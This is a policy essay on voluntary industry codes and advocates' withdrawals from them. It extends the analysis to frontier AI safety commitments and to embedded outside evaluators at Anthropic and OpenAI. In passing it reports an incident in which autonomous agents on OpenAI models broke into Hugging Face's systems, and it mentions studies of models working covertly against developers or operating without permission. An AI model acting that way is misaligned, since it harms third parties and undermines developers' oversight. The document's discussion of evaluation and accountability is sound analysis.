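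MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives "are not effective tools for holding corporations accountable", protecting people from abuses or compensating victims. It found them useful for learning and building trust, and thought they could achieve good results while companies wanted to change, but could do little once that goodwill ran out. It therefore wanted governments to treat the existence of such an initiative as a sign that a law was missing.

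The review also describes how withdrawals can lead to more withdrawals. When some advocates leave, companies take a larger role, and the problems the advocates feared then occur. Some long-term donors had told MSI Integrity privately that they would stop funding these initiatives. Companies were leaving too. In 2017 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's left Fairtrade and created its own "Fairly Traded" label, and the confectioner Mondelez moved several chocolate bars to its own scheme.

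The facial recognition talks fit this account, but the FLA does not, because its inspections became more independent after the unions refused to join. MSI Integrity also did not compare initiatives that lost their advocates with those that kept them. Its main finding is that these initiatives generally fail to protect people. If that includes initiatives where advocates have stayed, departures are unlikely to be the main reason for weak codes.

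In its review, MSI Integrity preferred agreements that workers' organisations design and can enforce. The Fair Food Program, which began on American farms in 2011, is one of the earliest. Under this model, large buyers sign binding commitments, pay suppliers extra to help them comply, and must stop buying from any supplier that refuses to correct violations. This gives suppliers a market reason to obey, as the Kimberley Process does for governments, but it also gives workers a way to enforce the rules. MSI Integrity admitted that the effectiveness of private rules of any kind needed more study, and it had not examined these newer agreements as thoroughly as the 40 initiatives it criticised.

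Thousands of companies have left the United Nations Global Compact, whose members pledge to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must report regularly on their progress. *The delisting dilemma* reports that more than 13,000 companies had joined by the end of 2014, but only 8,300 were still active. The Compact removes companies that fail to report, so most of these departures were not protests. Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* notes that 372 of that year's expulsions came in the second half, when 729 new companies joined. A growing membership can therefore hide many departures, which is a reason for caution about the totals that the Partnership on AI and the Responsibility Deal published.

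*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020) analysed all 15,853 companies that had belonged to the UN Global Compact between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Knudsen (2011), in *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact*, had also found that small firms were more likely to be removed and that geography mattered. Companies in countries where the Compact had a local network were less likely to leave. Regular contact with other members may have kept them involved, or the networks may have formed where companies were already more committed.

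The study is less reliable on whether early members are more likely to stay. The published article reports that companies that joined early were less likely to leave. An earlier version with the same number of companies, *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United Nations Global Compact* (2018), reported the opposite. The results may differ because of how researchers allowed for time, since a company that joined in 2001 had many more years in which to miss a report than one that joined in 2013. Until someone explains the reversal, the finding only weakly supports the idea that a company is easier to keep once it has paid most of a code's costs.

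None of this measures how companies respond when advocates leave. The UN Global Compact does show how quietly civil society groups can disappear. *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants* (Rasche, 2016) found that the number of active non-business participants, among them many advocacy groups, fell from 5,332 to 2,983 between two monthly bulletins, apparently because the Compact had removed those that failed to file a report.

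### Poor processes with good effects, and the reverse

A code can do good or harm whether or not its process is fair. Some theorists of deliberative democracy therefore assess both the code and the wider system of laws, campaigns, markets and other codes on the same subject. For each, they ask whether participants can reason freely, whether all relevant views are represented and whether the discussion changes anything. They also ask whether the wider system would be better off without the code.

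The Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety had good effects despite a flawed process. More than 200 clothing brands and retailers signed it with trade unions after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, killing over 1,100 people. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee. The factory owners who had to carry out the repairs had none, and the Bangladeshi government could only advise. But the Accord was legally binding, and it led to repairs in many of the roughly 1,600 factories it covered. It also encouraged the government to make union registration more transparent, and a group of mainly American retailers responded with their own safety programme.

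About 800 factories still had safety problems near the end of the Accord's five years, and factory owners and the government opposed extending it. The disaster had also prompted a national safety plan and pressure from the United States and the EU, so the improvements were not all due to the Accord.

Critics cite the Forest Stewardship Council as the opposite case. It gives environmental, social and economic interests a chamber each, an unusually fair arrangement. But the critics argue that it mostly certified forests in northern Europe that were in the least danger, and drew attention and effort away from local schemes that might have done more for rainforests. The second claim is hard to prove because nobody knows whether the local schemes would have grown without the council.

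If ministers cite a weak code as a reason not to legislate, an advocacy group's walkout may help the public even though it makes the code worse. The health groups in Britain had grounds for this view, since Lansley had offered the pledges as an alternative to tough regulation. However, no new law can be traced to the British walkout of 2013 or the American one of 2015. Judging a code as part of a wider system also depends on which laws, campaigns and rival codes the analyst includes, and a broad selection can make almost any code look useful or harmful.

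### What eight cases cannot show

Advocates tend to leave codes that are already weak, so comparing the codes they left with the codes they stayed in will make departures look more harmful than they are. Suppose there are 100 codes, half weak and half strong, and that departures have no effect. Suppose also that 60% of the weak codes and 20% of the strong ones fail. If advocates leave 20 weak codes and 5 strong ones, 13 of the 25 codes they leave will fail (52%), compared with 27 of the other 75 (36%). The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from which codes the advocates chose to leave.

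Publicity creates another bias. Reporters and scholars notice when nine groups resign with a joint statement, but few people notice when a group stops attending, as EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International may have done at the Partnership on AI. Successful threats to leave are even harder to find, because when a company gives way, the advocates stay and nobody records a withdrawal. The famous cases therefore overrepresent threats that failed.

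There are also only eight cases, and they are connected. The ACLU and EFF appear in several, and the doctor Ian Gilmore appears in both alcohol cases. Anyone who scores seven possible causes after learning how the cases ended can easily find a spurious pattern.

No case shows what would have happened if the advocates had stayed in the facial recognition negotiations. The closest comparisons are NTIA's app and drone codes, and their poor adoption suggests that the facial recognition code would have gone unused anyway.

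### The case for leaving and the case for staying

Much of the practical case for leaving concerns limited resources. Van Huijstee warns that taking part in the talks requires research, long meetings, expert knowledge of the market and close attention to draft texts. The burden is heaviest in poorer countries, where several initiatives may invite the same few capable organisations, leaving them less time for the work they were founded to do. For this reason, some of the campaigners she describes think joint initiatives are worth trying only when other methods have failed or seem certain to fail.

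A group that stays may also judge the result too kindly. Van Huijstee points out that insiders notice better understanding between the parties, while people who live with the harm see that little has changed. A group unsure whether to leave should therefore ask the workers, patients or residents it speaks for, as well as the colleague who attends the meetings.

The same guide distinguishes companies that face a real business difficulty, which the talks could help to solve, from companies that are deliberately delaying, with whom further dialogue is probably useless. It can be hard to tell them apart, but advocates can offer a narrower demand and see whether the company changes its position. The privacy groups tried this in 2015, without success.

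Before leaving, advocates can also try negotiating with individual companies instead of trade associations. Van Huijstee observes that trade associations represent both the best and the worst companies in an industry, and may be able to agree only to what the least willing member accepts. An individual company may have more freedom, although Facebook and Microsoft also rejected the privacy groups' proposal.

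Staying is most valuable where a seat carries real power, as it did for the FLA's civil society members, or gives rare access to a government, as it did for the African groups in the Kimberley Process. A group that gives up such a seat also risks being replaced by a less independent one.

Civil society groups can also stay in a code and still criticise companies publicly. The Clean Clothes Campaign sits on the board of the Fair Wear Foundation alongside clothing industry associations. When it publicly criticised a brand that belonged to one of the associations, some board members questioned whether they should remain. The two sides then agreed that the campaign would first let the association contact its member, and could go public if this failed. The arrangement gives companies a warning and lets advocates keep their main means of pressure, though the parties still argue about when private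 talks have gone on long enough.

On balance, leaving makes most sense when companies have refused a demand that the group cannot give up, most other credible groups will leave too, and courts, legislators or large customers offer another way to get the rule it wants. The privacy groups of 2015 nearly met all three conditions, since some states already had biometric laws. Reporters Without Borders had a weaker case because it left the EU talks alone, while other groups were still winning changes to the text. It could reasonably answer that it had nothing to gain from a code that offered so little on its own subject.

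Fear of losing access is a weaker reason to stay in negotiations than it may seem. The ACLU and EFF returned to NTIA for the drone talks within two months of walking out, and the European Commission tried to persuade the health groups to return. But the British health groups that refused to sign in 2011 lost regular contact with the government.

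## Commitments by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made several sets of safety promises since 2023, mostly to governments. No advocacy group signed any of them, so civil society groups cannot withdraw from them. Three other parties could weaken these promises by leaving: the outside evaluators who check them, the companies' employees, and the companies themselves.

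### Who wrote the promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and to report publicly on what their models could not safely do. The White House settled the text with the companies. Vice President Kamala Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July 2023, but they did not sign it.

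The British and South Korean governments obtained the next set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed at first and 20 in the end, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

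President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under its four "layers of controls and audits", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee the other three. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at their own regular meetings. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments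 in 2023, are not among the six companies.

Two chief executives had already made a more specific promise without negotiating it with anyone. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay committing the company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same that day.

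| Commitment | Who settled the text | Civil society's part | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | The administration and the companies | Separate meetings | None required on compliance |
| Seoul, 2024 | Two governments and the developers | No signature | None required on compliance |
| White House accord, 2026 | The administration and six companies | No role in the text | An evaluator the company chooses |
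| Embedding pledges, 2026 | Each company alone | Non-profit evaluators bargained over access afterwards | Evaluators inside the company |

The evaluators are the closest these arrangements have to a civil society participant. Many are non-profits, and they resemble the local groups that check factory audits for the Fair Wear Foundation. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve such organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, to be neither owned nor governed by developers, and to have no other significant business with them. One member of the forum, the Center for Democracy & Technology, walked out of the facial recognition talks in 2015.

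### How well the promises have held

The fullest scoring of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric, applied it to all 16 companies and gave credit only for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

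A company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its model weights, so a score of zero may reflect secrecy rather than poor security. The scores therefore measure how much compliance outsiders can verify, which is a lower bound on actual compliance. Low scores are still a serious problem for a voluntary commitment, because regulators and customers cannot act on a breach they cannot see.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because anyone could see whether a developer had published a framework. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, leaving eight of the 20 signatories without one. It was harder to judge whether developers followed their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety document for the model. In a letter organised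 by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. The episode shows that people outside the negotiations can still publicly accuse a signatory of breaking a commitment if they can see what the signatory has failed to do.

Anthropic made the clearest retreat from a promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with one based on published plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

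Anthropic cited competition as its reason for the change, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is when the new policy lets it lapse. Chris Painter of METR was also concerned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people would become alarmed. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which Anthropic signed and which contains no exception for a company in a close race.

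A simple example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose two rival developers would each gain 2 from a joint pause, because they value the added safety more than the time lost. If only one pauses, it loses 8 because its rival takes its customers, and the rival gains 7. If neither pauses, both get 0, so neither will pause alone. Each would also cheat on a joint agreement if nobody could detect it, because 7 is more than 2. But if the honest company resumes work as soon as it discovers the cheating, both return to 0. With an 80% chance of discovery, cheating yields an average of only 20% × 7 = 1.4, less than the 2 from keeping the agreement. With these invented figures, the chance of discovery must exceed about 71% for the agreement to hold.

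The example supports Anthropic's claim that pausing alone is expensive. It also suggests that a company that believes this should offer a conditional pause and make its own conduct easy to verify. Amodei proposed something close to this seven months later, when he called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

### What the evaluators obtained

Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that staff who worked inside one company would carry its secrets to another. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it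 was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's position had changed by 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team is isolated even from METR colleagues working on other projects with the company.

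METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level, reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

The first evaluator that Anthropic named was a business, Accenture's AI subsidiary Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced Faculty's role on the day the evaluators published their letter, and reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it set up a group with Anthropic to do this with Claude, Anthropic's model. It is hard to see how this arrangement meets the forum's condition about other significant business. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet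 settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements are narrower than Altman's pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the terms. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine one large training run, although it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits which employees they can talk to.

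None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, called this a retreat. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them, since a six-week review is neither ongoing nor employee-like. However, OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and plans a second, longer assessment by Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

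Outside evaluation has already produced findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed with part of the company's self-assessment, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that by her reading the company had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic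 acceleration".

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is valid, because publishing the method would increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell which reason decided any particular redaction. McCandlish added that METR's review began well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

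### Who could walk out

**Evaluators.** An evaluator's departure makes a code less credible, much as the advocates' departure did in 2015, and METR's would matter more than most because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. If it left, it would lose no fees, but it would lose the access it needs to do this kind of work.

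Early in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start to operate without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any of the four companies could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR offered this option partly to protect its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central. METR stood by its conclusions, but the arrangement reversed an advocate's usual position in negotiations, since the companies could leave without anyone hearing of it.

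A similar worry shaped the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six because they found gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report.

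Gyges thinks METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic, because it has too few staff, has social ties to people at the companies and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The last objection is the most important. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. METR made a related point about itself years earlier in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which described its early work with developers as informal pilots.

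A developer would find it hard to replace several evaluators that left together. The evaluators' September letter gives them a public standard for deciding when to leave, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by October. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's members are as separate as they appear, since many share funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and some share people with one another or with the developers. Close ties would make a joint exit easier to arrange, but also weaker evidence than the joint withdrawal of 2015, because a critic could dismiss it as one decision.

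An evaluator that withdraws also needs to be able to explain why. A contract seen by Reuters lets a developer forbid the publication of confidential information, and a group that cannot describe the problem can only make what Hirschman called a silent exit. Some newer terms help by letting METR publicly contest Anthropic's redactions and letting Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee had told it. A right to announce a withdrawal and give the general reasons would be a natural addition, and would place very little burden on an honest developer.

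Skilled staff are harder to replace than advocates, which gives them power over their employer. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The employees were defending Altman and, in many cases, the value of their shares, so the episode does not show that staff would act together for a safety rule.

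Employees who left over safety have mostly done so one at a time, with less effect. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Under the company's exit agreements, departing staff had also risked losing their vested shares if they criticised it, so speaking out could cost them a great deal of money. OpenAI dropped the clause that month, after the press reported it.

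**Signatory companies.** A company can leave the White House accord by doing less than it promised, since the text contains no penalties and lets each signatory choose its own evaluator. The closest precedent is the advertisers' departure from Do Not Track. A developer's exit could do more harm than theirs did, because its competitors might feel obliged to follow. Anthropic's change of policy in February was in effect a partial exit, and the company gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason.

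### What applies without a promise

The comparison of older codes found that companies joined when staying out would be worse for them than joining. For frontier developers, the disadvantage of staying out varies from place to place.

| Place | What applies anyway | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims | No specific frontier AI law when the six companies signed the accord |
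| California | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents, since January 2026 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident, from January 2027 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | The AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | The signatories' most detailed reports stay confidential |
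| South Korea | A general AI law, since January 2026 | A grace period of at least a year for fines |
| Britain | No frontier AI law | Testing depends on the developers' cooperation |

The Californian law SB 53 comes closest to making developers' promises binding. A large developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can penalise it for not following that framework. But the developer can lawfully change the framework, even to remove a promise, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for this law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the law did not cover the pause pledge when the company removed it.

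SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which makes it safer for them to raise concerns without leaving. Unlike the Illinois law on biometric data, it gives members of the public no right to sue when a company violates its framework. A penalty of $1 million is also small for companies that hope for valuations of a trillion dollars.

The threat of stricter American law is weak too. The accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which is as vague as the threat behind the British copyright talks. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gives developers some reason to expect that fewer of those laws will remain as a fallback.

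If METR ended its work at OpenAI, American law would not require OpenAI to replace it. Europe is the exception, because the AI Act's duties would still apply if an evaluator or advocacy group withdrew from the EU code.

### Where the older cases transfer poorly

Perhaps half a dozen companies train the most powerful AI models, whereas the Responsibility Deal had hundreds of signatories and could lose any one of them without much effect. Having so few developers makes an agreement easier to reach but also much easier to wreck, because a single developer that stays out may create most of the risk the others are trying to avoid. The number of members therefore indicates almost nothing about whether an AI code is succeeding, although it is a weak indicator for clothing or alcohol codes.

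AI developers may also face a greater competitive risk than clothing brands did. A brand that paid for better inspections lost some profit, but a developer that pauses may lose its position for good, or believes that it may, and each month of restraint helps its rivals more as progress accelerates. Faster progress also leaves less time to reform a code, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Fair Labor Association took more than three years to stop brands from choosing their own inspectors, and the forestry industry's scheme took about ten to approach its rival's standards. Reforms that slow might arrive after several generations of models.

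Governments have more at stake in frontier AI than they had in whether a shop could identify its customers. They want it for defence, economic growth and advantage over other states, so a convener may press for weaker rules. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A very large customer was trying to punish a supplier for keeping its standards, whereas universities had punished clothing brands for low ones. Washington also temporarily stopped American developers from giving their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. It lifted the block in autumn 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

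The people at risk from frontier AI often cannot object by refusing to buy it. Shoppers can refuse a sweatshirt or a diamond, but someone harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have bought anything from the developer whose model helped to cause it. The developer's customers may also prefer the more capable and more dangerous product. Demand from buyers kept the Fair Labor Association alive without a law, but it is a poor substitute for a law on frontier AI.

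These differences mostly make voluntary promises by AI developers more fragile than the older codes, whether or not civil society groups walk out. Scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, shared this view. They wrote about a month after the accord that voluntary commitments were insufficient, and they wanted a new body to set safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes, which is a reason to doubt the most extreme dangers, though the engineering would still need to be checked.

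### The case for agreements among companies alone

Company-only agreements can be much faster. NTIA's facial recognition talks took 28 months to produce a three-page document, while Anthropic had evaluators in place 33 days after Amodei's essay. A few companies with similar technical knowledge can agree on a testing method in weeks, without having to explain each term to a hundred participants or wait for consensus among groups that disagree about whether the technology should exist.

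Developers meeting privately can also discuss matters that should not be raised in an open meeting. If one developer finds a way round the safeguards that stop models from helping to make a biological weapon, its competitors need the details quickly, but the public is safer if those details stay private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about such weaknesses and threats. They could hardly do this in meetings open to anyone, as NTIA's were.

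AI companies can examine one another more skillfully than most outsiders can. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were more willing than expected to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, refusing up to 70% in one test. A trade association representing both companies would probably have left out these findings, since each was unwelcome to the other company's closest rival. The two later came close to another such deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

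The science of testing AI models is young, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found widespread questions about its methods and the independence of evaluators. Including more advocates in the negotiations would not answer the questions about methods. It might even slow the work, if experts spent their time defending provisional methods to people who wanted a firm rule.

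Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, so each has a reason to expose the other's faults, but both want to keep their training methods secret, avoid strict regulation and continue to build more capable models. A company-only agreement has nobody to argue the other side on those subjects, just as the facial recognition talks had nobody to do so after civil society groups withdrew in June 2015. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", and much the same would be true of a competitor's access.

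Questions about how to test a model can be separated from questions about how much risk is acceptable. Companies can reasonably decide among themselves how to test whether a model resists a particular attack, since this is technical and often confidential, as long as an outsider can later verify the result. But people outside the company have at least as good a claim as the developer to decide how much risk they should bear so that it can keep its lead.
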